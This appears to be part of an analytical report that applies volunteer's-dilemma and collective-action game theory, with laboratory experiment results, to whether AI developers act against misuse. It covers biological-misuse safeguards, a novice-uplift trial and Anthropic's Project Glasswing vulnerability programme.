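| Number of parties | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
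|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

A larger group contains more possible volunteers, but each relies more on the others, and the second effect is stronger. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards *K*/*U*, the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 50 per cent here. A worse threat makes inaction less likely because stopping it brings a larger benefit. If the benefit is ten times the cost, nobody acts in 1 per cent of cases with two parties and in 8 per cent with ten.

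On average, the parties gain nothing from the chance to free ride, because the risk that nobody acts offsets the possible benefit of somebody else acting. Each party's expected payoff is exactly *U* − *K*, the same as if it had paid for the repairs itself. That is 4 million dollars for each of the two firms.

*Let George Do It*, a paper on the same game, links this result to Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good. But the result depends on each volunteer bearing the full cost. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls steeply as more parties volunteer. If that cost is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to provide the good. Ten firms that could divide the repairs among their engineers would be better placed than ten that each had to hire a full team.

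### When one party has more at stake

Now suppose one firm expects to lose $20 million and the other $5 million, while the repairs still cost $4 million. Each firm would still act if it were sure the other would not, so this is still a volunteer's dilemma. In the mixed equilibrium, the firm with more to lose is, counterintuitively, less likely to volunteer.

Each firm's probability of acting depends on the other firm's stakes, not its own, because a firm will leave its choice open only if acting and waiting are equally good for it. The larger firm's cost is 4/20 of its benefit, so the smaller firm must wait with a probability of 20 per cent and act with a probability of 80 per cent. The smaller firm's cost is 4/5 of its benefit, so the larger firm must wait with a probability of 80 per cent and act with a probability of 20 per cent.

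*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) illustrates this strange result with three bystanders who see somebody drowning in a lake. Only one of them can swim, yet in the mixed equilibrium the swimmer is the least likely of the three to jump in.

The two equilibria with a single volunteer still exist when the stakes are unequal, but one now stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on the most conspicuous solution, which here would be for the firm with more to lose to volunteer. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players choose between equilibria gives the same answer by comparing what each player would lose by departing from each equilibrium.

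If the larger firm is expected to pay, it gives up a net gain of 16 million by not paying, and the smaller firm wastes 4 million by paying as well. The product of these losses is 64. If the smaller firm is expected to pay instead, it loses only 1 million by not paying, and the larger firm again wastes 4 million by also paying, so the product is 4. The equilibrium with the higher product is the safer choice when each firm is unsure what the other will do, so the larger firm pays.

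For a volunteer's dilemma, then, the theory permits two opposite predictions about whether the hardest-hit party will be the one to act.

### Who volunteers in the laboratory

Diekmann tested the two predictions on 328 students at the University of Mannheim, whom the experimenters recruited in the cafeteria at lunchtime. Each student faced one version of the game on a questionnaire, with a benefit of 100 points, worth 10 German marks or about 6 dollars. The versions differed in the cost of acting to the student and to the other player or players. Diekmann analysed the answers of the 301 students who had understood the payoffs. For groups of two the results were:

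| Own cost | Other player's cost | Predicted to act in the mixed equilibrium | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 19% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 84% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 7% |

The last two rows have the same ratios of cost to benefit as the firms with 20 and 5 million at stake. Players with the lower ratio usually acted, and those with the higher one hardly ever did. This is roughly what we would expect from Schelling's argument, and almost exactly the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts.

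The mixed equilibrium is much better at predicting how often nobody acts. It predicts 16 per cent for this pair, and the observed rates imply 15 per cent if the two players choose independently, because 16 per cent of the favoured players waited and 93 per cent of the others did. When everyone can see who ought to act, the other party stops being a backup. If several AI developers all assume that the one with the most exposed customers will deal with a threat, the others may all be unprepared if it does not.

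The experiment had weaknesses. The students made one decision each, and the experimenters did not actually match them with other players, so nobody could learn from a partner's behaviour. A later experiment at Loyola Marymount University did match its subjects, 144 undergraduates who made 24 decisions each in groups that changed every round. Each member of a group received a dollar if at least one of them acted, and those who acted paid either 20 or 60 cents.

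In pairs that knew both costs, when acting cost one player 20 cents and the other 60 cents, the 20-cent player acted 92 per cent of the time and the 60-cent player 16 per cent. In the mixed equilibrium, they would have acted 40 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively. When both costs were 20 cents, each player acted only 51 per cent of the time. These rates imply that nobody acted in about 24 per cent of the pairs with two 20-cent players, but in only about 7 per cent of the pairs with one. Help was less likely when both players could provide it cheaply because it was no longer obvious who should.

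In *Take one for the team!*, Diekmann and Przepiorka asked whether groups settle on such a division of labour without discussion or punishment. In their unequal groups, the member with the lowest cost also did most of the volunteering.

### Larger groups

The evidence is less clear when there are more than two players, as is usual for AI developers. In Diekmann's groups of five, players with a cost of 40 acted only 30 per cent of the time when the other four had a cost of 50, compared with 67 per cent when they faced just one such player. Being the obvious volunteer did not protect them from diffusion of responsibility. Players with a cost of 50 who knew that one of the other four had a lower cost acted 56 per cent of the time, far more than the theory of a single obvious volunteer predicts. Diekmann suspected that the 56 per cent figure was a fluke, since none of his three earlier experiments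 had produced so much volunteering, but he thought that only repeating the experiment could settle it.

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) later reached a more hopeful conclusion, which they stated in their title, *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*. In their study, one volunteer was enough to punish a rule-breaker for the whole group, but had to do so at personal expense. A developer that closes a criminal gang's accounts and publishes the gang's methods is in a somewhat similar position, although it may also lose customers to developers that do neither.

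The formula's prediction that larger groups fail more often has also held up poorly. Individual students at Loyola Marymount were less likely to act in groups of six than in pairs. But when they knew one another's costs, the larger number of possible volunteers more than made up for this, and nobody acted in 14 per cent of the groups of six, compared with 18.5 per cent of the pairs. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), subjects played once in groups of 3 to about 100. Willingness to volunteer did not simply fall as the groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. The figure of 46 per cent for ten parties therefore describes the mixed equilibrium and is not a forecast for ten AI developers.

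These results are also hard to apply to the hardest-hit party. Diekmann and the Loyola Marymount experiment gave players different costs, whereas the hardest-hit party differs from the others in what it stands to lose. In the theory only the ratio of cost to benefit matters, so a cost of 20 with a benefit of 100 is the same as a cost of 4 with a benefit of 20, but people may see these cases differently. When the player with a cost of 20 acts instead of the one with a cost of 80, the pair saves 60 points, so a student who cared about the pair's total would want that player to act. If acting would cost either of two firms 4 million, the total is the same whichever pays, so this reason for choosing the hardest-hit firm disappears. That firm may even feel that, as the main victim, it should be the last to pay.

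### Action or hardening

In these games a player could only act or wait. Other experiments test the choice that matters in the counterterrorism models, between acting against the threat and hardening one's own defences. *Terrorism Experiments* (Arce, Croson and Eckel, 2011) reviews the early ones and argues that laboratory work can partly replace missing field data, since little is recorded about how governments decide counterterrorism policy and there is no way to observe what they would have done under another policy.

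In *Counterterrorism strategies in the lab* (Arce, Bakshi and colleagues, 2011), students chose between acting, doing nothing and hardening. *The UN in the lab* (Kass, Fatas and colleagues, 2014) gives detailed results for 34 of these students. They played a game with the payoffs from the three-choice table for equally exposed parties, with 7 added to each, so hardening was again the dominant strategy.

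The students played 20 rounds with the same partner, then a 21st with a new partner for ten times as much money.

| | Acted | Did nothing | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| Rounds 1–20 | 56% | 8% | 37% |
| Round 21 | 26% | 6% | 68% |

Most students began by choosing the action that helped both players, even though in theory they had no selfish reason to. When they had a new partner and more at stake, more than two thirds became less cooperative, and no pair acted together.

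Kass and colleagues regard the last round as the best test of the one-round theory, but several things changed at once in that round. The stakes were higher, the partner was a stranger, the players had experience, and there was no later round in which a partner could return a favour. In the earlier rounds, a player was more likely to act if the partner had just done so. AI developers have a lot of money at stake, like the players in the last round, but they also meet the same rivals repeatedly, as players did in the first 20 rounds.

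Arce and colleagues also compared fixed payoffs with uncertain ones that had the same average, where a player might or might not suffer an attack. Uncertainty made the collective problem worse. Subjects also became more self-interested with experience, which counts against the hope that parties will simply learn to cooperate.

Kass and colleagues then ran three more versions, each with 36 students, in which a player who acted could pass part of the cost to the other player. Hardening remained the dominant strategy in all three.

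| Share of the cost passed on | Acted, rounds 1–20 | Acted, round 21 | Hardened, round 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 26% | 68% |
| One sixth | 54% | 11% | 78% |
| One third | 72% | 39% | 61% |
| One half | 89% | 69% | 31% |

Passing on half the cost changed most players' behaviour, even in the last round, but passing on a sixth had no effect. When a player's partner acted, sharing half the cost reduced the player's gain from hardening instead of acting from 4 to 1. It also raised the payoff for acting while the partner hardened from 1 to 4. The students evidently considered how much they would give up by choosing another strategy, as well as which strategy was dominant.

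Real budgets can be split among several uses. In *Global Security Policies Against Terrorism and the Free Riding Problem*, Colombier, Masclet and colleagues (2009) had players represent countries and divide tokens among three uses. Tokens spent on collective action reduced the chance of any attack. Tokens spent on national protection made an attack on that country less likely and an attack on another country correspondingly more likely. The rest went to projects unrelated to security. After controlling for attitudes to risk, the researchers found that most players put very little into collective action and a great deal into national protection. Contributions to collective action rose significantly when players could pay to punish or reward one another.

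These experiments support the claim that parties harden too much when they are equally exposed. They do not test whether the hardest-hit party breaks the pattern, because neither player in Kass and colleagues' game was hit harder than the other. In the volunteer's dilemma experiments, some players had more reason to act than others, but nobody could harden. Testing the prediction that one party acts while the other hardens would require an experiment with unequal losses and all three choices. Such an experiment could show, for example, whether a player whose benefit from acting was 10 acted as theory predicts, or was too angry to act because the other player was safe in hardening.

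### Allies and AI developers

Students playing for a few dollars differ greatly from a government or a company with lawyers, shareholders and years of experience with its rivals. Colombier and colleagues accept this. They wanted to test the reasoning in the models, not to reproduce terrorism. The experiments are useful for that purpose, because if students who know every payoff do not behave as the mixed equilibrium predicts, there is little reason to expect an AI developer's security team to do so. But the exact rates should not be applied to developers. Unlike the students, developers can watch one another before deciding, talk to one another, and do part of a job, and they compete for customers.

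Decisions in military alliances are closer in scale to the ones considered here. In the 1960s Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued that large allies tend to spend a larger share of their national income on defence than small ones. Shares are the right comparison because a large country would spend more in total anyway. The reasoning resembles Varian's result for efforts that add up, with the large ally as the party that has more to protect.

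Even a clear pattern in those shares would be hard to interpret. A large country may spend more because it has colonies to hold, arms factories to support or ambitions of its own, with its allies' safety as a by-product, and a small country may spend little because nobody threatens it. Much of an alliance's budget also pays for deterrence by threat, which becomes a public good only when an ally promises to retaliate on behalf of others, and a developer that threatens to sue whoever attacks its own systems has not promised to do that.

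Counterterrorism budgets similarly cannot show how much less the United States would have spent on action against terrorists if its allies had done more. According to Colombier and colleagues, American federal spending on security against terrorism rose from $15 billion in 2001 to about $32 billion in 2003, while the United States was also leading the military action in Afghanistan. The hardest-hit party strengthened its own defenses and acted against the threat at the same time, as the models predict when a party need not choose between the two.

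Treaties give a more direct test of whether states can organise joint action. Colombier and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Enders, Sandler and Cauley, which found that international conventions had no statistically significant effect on hijackings or on crimes against diplomats. They say this is because the conventions had no means of enforcement and many countries could not afford to comply.

Agreements need less enforcement in a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the two firms with 8 million each at stake agree that the first will repair the library. The first has no reason to break the agreement as long as it believes the second will wait, and the second has no reason to pay as well, so a public announcement could be enough. If each firm can protect itself more cheaply than it can repair the library, however, both would gain by breaking the same agreement. AI developers that want to divide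 protective work therefore need to know which of these situations they are in, which depends largely on how well each can protect itself alone.

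## How does uncertainty about payoffs change the decision?

In most of the games so far, the parties knew what they would lose and gain by acting. A developer deciding whether to act against an AI-enabled threat may not know whether the action will work, how much harm the threat would do, how much effort is enough, or what the other parties stand to gain or lose. It may not even know whether the action will do more harm than good. Most of these uncertainties make a party less likely or slower to act, but the last can also lead it to act when it should not.

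### Whether the action works

Suppose the hardest-hit party gains 8 if its action succeeds and loses 6 by attempting it, whether or not it succeeds. If the chance of success is *p*, its expected net gain is 8*p* − 6, so it acts only if *p* is above 75 per cent. At 60 per cent, it would expect to lose 1.2.

If success also brings the other party 4, the attempt is worthwhile for the two together whenever its chance of success exceeds 50 per cent. Between 50 and 75 per cent, nobody acts even though the two would gain on average. The option of hardening further raises the chance of success a party needs before it will act. In the earlier game with three choices, hardening brought a net gain of 2, so a party with a benefit of 10 would need an 80 per cent chance of success to prefer acting, compared with 60 per cent if its only alternative were to do nothing.

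A cheap test of whether the action would work can help. With it, the hardest-hit party, whose benefit is 8, would act only in the 60 per cent of cases where the action works, and gain 2 each time. The test is therefore worth 1.2 to that party and 2.4 to the other, which gains 4 in the same cases. If the test costs 2, the hardest-hit party won't buy it alone, although it is worth 3.6 to the two together. Information about whether protective action works is itself a public good, and parties can free ride on it too.

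Doubt about success can also give a second party a reason to act, whereas in the basic volunteer's dilemma its effort would be wasted. Suppose each attempt to repair a library costs $4 million and has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. A second attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50 to 75 per cent. That increase is worth $5 million to a firm with $20 million at stake, so the firm would pay for the second attempt. If each attempt had a 90 per cent chance of success, the second would be worth only $1.8 million, and the firm would leave the work to the first party.

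### How large the harm is

Uncertainty about the size of the harm need not change the decision. If a party cares only about the average result and has to decide now, it has as much reason to act against a threat that is equally likely to cause it 4 or 12 units of harm as against one that is certain to cause it 8.

The decision does change if the party can wait to learn the size of the harm. If it pays 6 now to prevent the harm, it gains 2 on average. If it waits, it can prevent the harm of 12 and accept the harm of 4, for an average gain of 3. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces that gain by more than 1. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

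Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of uncertain harm in an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten and did not know the experiment was about climate change. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

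If a player's nine partners buy 15 chips each, the player can complete the total by spending €6 on 15 more. Buying none would save the €6 but forgo €0.75 in returns and trigger the €15 loss. Any loss above €5.25 is therefore enough to deter the player from free riding, as long as the others buy their 15 chips each.

In a second version, the loss was equally likely to be any amount from €10 to €20. In a third, the number of chips needed was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. A fourth had both uncertainties. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had paid. Ten groups played each version.

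| Chips needed | Loss per player if the group fell short | Average number of chips bought | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the harm did not weaken cooperation. The two failures in the first version each happened because one player bought far fewer chips than pledged. But even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above the €5.25 needed to make cooperation worthwhile. The experiment did not include a harm that might be zero, which is a real possibility when a developer cannot tell whether its model would help anyone make a weapon.

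### How much effort averts the harm

Uncertainty about the number of chips needed had a much larger effect. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 raises the chance of success by one percentage point. A player pays €1 for such a chip and gets €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the higher chance of success and €0.05 from the return. The ten players together get €2. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but no player has a selfish reason to buy any of the expensive ones, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

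The players' promises also became less reliable. With an uncertain threshold and a known loss, they proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged enough to reach 158, but bought only 77. Eighty-two per cent of them bought fewer than they had pledged. When both the threshold and the loss were certain, 98 per cent bought at least as many as they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the level of uncertainty about a threshold at which cooperation breaks down. They tested 500 students, 100 for each of five threshold ranges with the same average. In theory, cooperation can hold only if the last chip is worth at least its price to the player who buys it. With a loss of €15, this requires a range no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

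| Chips needed | Value of the last €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 version, every group suffered it. Narrowing the range may therefore achieve little until it crosses the dividing line. Going from 100 chips to 30 helped no group avoid the loss, while going from 20 to 10 helped several. The first and last rows match the 2012 figures so exactly that they probably come from the same groups and are not a separate confirmation.

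Other experiments also find that groups struggle more when the threshold is uncertain. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Developers and states are usually in this worse position, since nobody can give them the odds. Groups were more likely to succeed when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. In the experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, an uncertain threshold was still better than none, because fear of crossing it gave players another reason to contribute.

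All of Barrett and Dannenberg's players had the same amount at stake. By the same arithmetic, a player with more to lose than the others would tolerate more uncertainty. Even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, a player who stood to lose more than €95 would gain by buying expensive chips, provided the others had already brought the total to 100. But that player could buy only 20 chips in all, so having more at stake would not help if the others bought too few.

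When one party can end the threat alone, uncertainty about the required effort can lead it to do more or to do nothing. Suppose success is worth eight units of effort to it. If it knows that six units are enough, it puts in six and gains two. If the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from five to seven units, its best choice is to put in seven, which guarantees success and a gain of one. If the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from three to nine, guaranteeing success would take nine units, which is more than success is worth, and any smaller effort would lose even more on average. The party therefore does nothing, even though the average requirement is still six.

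This changes if the party can see whether the threat has ended. It can then pay one unit at a time and stop when it succeeds, paying 6 on average even with the widest range. A team repairing software can sometimes do this, because it can test the repaired code and watch whether attacks stop. A developer adding safeguards against biological weapons has much less evidence, because it may see no attack even if its safeguards are inadequate.

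### What others stand to gain or lose

A party that doesn't know another's benefits or costs from acting may wait to see whether the other acts first. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, modelled this as a waiting game in which every party values the public good equally but knows only its own cost of providing it. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, explain that the game has an equilibrium in which parties with higher costs wait longer, so the party with the lowest cost eventually acts.

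A simple case shows how long this can take. Two firms would each save $10 million if either repaired a shared library. Each knows its own cost and knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10 million. Delay shrinks what both can gain at a rate of 10 per cent a month. Waiting a little longer costs a firm part of its own net gain, but brings some chance that the other firm will pay instead. Let *k* be the firm's cost as a share of its benefit, and *r* the monthly rate at which the gain shrinks. The two effects balance when the firm waits for

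(1/*r*) [1/(1 − *k*) + ln(1 − *k*) − 1] months.

A firm that can do the repairs for $2 million waits about eight days. At $5 million it waits about three months, and at $8 million almost two years. If the firms' costs are $5 million and $8 million, the $5 million firm does the work after three months, when about a quarter of the possible gain has been lost. The firms would avoid that delay if they knew each other's costs. But each has a reason to exaggerate its own, because a firm that seems unlikely to act puts more pressure on the other to act.

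Adding parties can shorten the delay. In this example, a firm with any given cost waits nine times as long with ten firms as with two, because nine others might act instead of one. But the lowest cost among ten firms is usually much lower than the lowest among two. If the lowest cost is at its average value in each case, the first firm acts after about 13 days with ten firms and about 29 days with two. Barbieri and Konrad reach a similar result in a model of competing groups, where members of larger groups are more reluctant to act but the group may still act sooner.

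Bilodeau and Slivinski analyse the case where every party knows the others' costs and benefits. If the game could go on forever, each party would have an equilibrium in which it alone acts at once, so theory would not predict who volunteers. They get a definite answer by assuming that the benefit lasts only until some final date. Each party then has a last moment at which acting is still worthwhile, because after that too little time remains for the benefit to outweigh the cost.

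Suppose the library will be obsolete in 24 months and future benefits lose value at 10 per cent a month. If the benefits lasted forever, they would be worth five times what the first firm spent on repairs and twice what the second firm spent. Because the library will become obsolete, the repairs are worthwhile for the first firm only until nearly month 22, and for the second only until about month 17. After month 17, the first firm knows that nobody else will act, so it acts itself. Just before then, the second firm knows that the first will act soon, so it waits. The first firm can foresee this, so it has no reason to hold out until month 17. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, so the first firm acts at once.

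When the parties have the same costs and time horizons, the hardest-hit party has the highest ratio of benefit to cost. It should therefore act immediately if the others can see how much it has at stake, but may delay if they cannot. The theory relies on the strong assumption that the parties reason backwards through every possible date and trust each other to do the same. It also assumes that they agree on who has the most to lose, but an AI developer may know how many of its customers are exposed to an attack while its rivals have to guess.

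### Whether the action does damage

Some actions leave everyone worse off. So far, this report has considered only actions that might fail or cost too much, but would help the other parties if they succeeded. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits became a pest that destroyed large areas of farmland.

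*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. In its model, several parties can each take an action that affects them all. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts if it believes the action would do more good than harm, but their estimates contain random errors. A harmful action will therefore happen if even one party is optimistic enough to take it, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a party.

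If the action's true value is *V* and *F* gives the probability that an error falls below a given size, one party wrongly judges the action to be good with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of *N* parties does so is

1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Suppose an action's true value is −1, and each party's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If each party acts whenever its estimate is positive, a single party will act wrongly 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one party acts rises to 29 per cent with two parties, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

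The curse works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. If a joint measure would bring a benefit of 1 and any of five parties can block it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is also 58 per cent. If any one party could take a good action alone, all five would have to misjudge it for it not to happen. The chance of that is about one in 10,000 if they lose nothing by acting.

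Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The parties can share their evidence before deciding. If they cannot communicate, each can estimate the action's value on the assumption that no other party favours acting. A cautious party would then require a higher initial estimate to act. If the true values of possible actions themselves vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two parties should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. The parties can also vote and accept the result. With five parties and a true value of −1, a majority vote reduces the chance of a wrong action from 58 per cent to 3 per cent.

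These figures assume that errors are independent. Five AI developers that rely on the same tests and outside experts may all be right or all be wrong, and then the chance of a wrong action stays close to 16 per cent. If they share a mistaken test, their agreement will look more reassuring than it is.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that their remedy might have done harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. A rule of deferring to his peers would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that societies may have discouraged independent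 action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for this. Neither point settles whether there is now too much independent action or too little, and the answer may depend on the kind of action.

The model also leaves out the cost of acting, which can offset the curse. Cost makes parties reluctant to act, and this reluctance causes free riding but can also prevent some mistakes. If each of five parties has to pay for the action and therefore acts only when its estimate is above 1, the chance that at least one takes an action with a true value of −1 falls from 58 to 11 per cent.

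We should therefore expect too little action when one party bears the burden, everyone benefits and the result is uncertain. Too much action is more likely when any of several parties can easily act alone, they judge independently, and others would suffer most of the damage from a mistake. Repairing a software library is usually an example of the first case. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw can be an example of the second, because it takes almost no effort and one publisher is enough to inform every attacker.

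### Safeguards against biological misuse

In 2025, two AI developers took precautions without having established that they were needed. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its safety policy that included stronger security against model theft and filters meant to block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It also described its decision as a precaution, made without definitive evidence that the system could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm.

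Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out such help.

Acting on a mere possibility can be reasonable when the harm is large. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent harm of 5,000 if the model is dangerous. For society as a whole, the safeguard is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.02 per cent. A developer that would bear one hundredth of the harm, for example through lawsuits or lost business, expects to gain from adding it only if the chance is above 2 per cent. A precautionary decision therefore does not show that a developer has put the public's interest above its own. Both companies had also published policies that tied safeguards to test results, so they had partly made the choice before they knew which model it would affect.

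The unilateralist's curse is more of a concern when a developer leaves safeguards out than when it adds them, because an unsafe release can harm everybody. An unnecessary safeguard mainly affects the developer's own customers, including some scientists with legitimate questions, and the developer can remove it later. If five developers have equally dangerous models and each judges independently whether safeguards are needed, one optimist is enough to make an unprotected model available. Requiring safeguards until tests rule out the danger has the same effect as requiring a higher estimate of the payoff before acting. It also means that some harmless models will carry unnecessary restrictions.

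The benefit of the safeguards depends on whether the models would help a novice without them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this, run between June and August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Anthropic's Opus 4 series, without the safety classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

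The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily account for the difference.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the individual steps of the tasks. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62.

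The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may lack the knowledge to notice such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, though some may have used them more because they were struggling.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6 to 12 per cent reliably would take around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

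The main result should therefore change a developer's mind only a little. Suppose the developer thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to make no difference or to double the success rate. The observed numbers are about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference than if it doubles the rate, even after choosing, for each possibility, the underlying success rate that best fits the data. The developer should lower its probability of a doubling from 50 to about 28 per cent. If safeguards are justified at any probability of 10 per cent or more, they are still justified after the trial.

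The trial may also understate the worst case. Participants had only a short training in using the models, and a determined attacker might become much better at it. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools specialised in biology make fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis that participants failed at. However, the trial supplied a working laboratory and separated the process into simplified tasks, so success in it would not show that a novice could make a dangerous virus alone.

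The results are available to any developer, including those that paid nothing towards them. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Joint funding can pay for a test that no single developer would find worth buying, and a trial four times as large would need more such funding.

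## When have AI developers acted alone against misuse?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not generally release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to defenders first so they could fix their software before attackers had anything as capable.

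This resembles the repair of the shared library in the invented case, but on a far larger scale. Whether it fits the theory depends on what Anthropic stood to lose, what it spent, who else gained, and how other developers responded. These details also matter for two older, smaller actions: closing attackers' accounts and repairing the checks that stop people from ordering dangerous DNA.

### Project Glasswing

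Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch of Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

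Most of the damage from cybercrime, which Anthropic puts at perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, falls on other companies and on public services. Anthropic also had something to lose, because it runs much of its own infrastructure on the open-source code it scanned, and a wave of attacks carried out with its model would have driven away customers and invited lawsuits and regulation. Based on losses alone, a large bank would have been more likely to act, but no bank had the model. In Varian's terms, Anthropic's stake was small but its cost of acting was far lower than anyone else's, and the ratio of stake to cost determines who acts.

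The cost to Anthropic is difficult to state in dollars. A credit costs the company only the computing power behind it, so if computing made up half the price, $100 million in credits would cost $50 million. If its machines were already full, the cost would be whatever other customers would have paid for the same capacity. Participants were to pay for their own use once the credits ran out, so the programme was also a way of finding customers. The price was $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced.

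Withholding the model also reduced sales, but only briefly. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes as a broadly available version that blocks cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders. General customers waited about two months for most of what the model could do. The full cyber abilities have stayed restricted for longer. According to Anthropic's November 2026 product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that version is still available only to vetted organisations, at about a third of the original price. By then the restriction was no longer purely Anthropic's choice, because American export controls had temporarily made an earlier version unavailable.

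### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On May 22, Anthropic's initial update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version.

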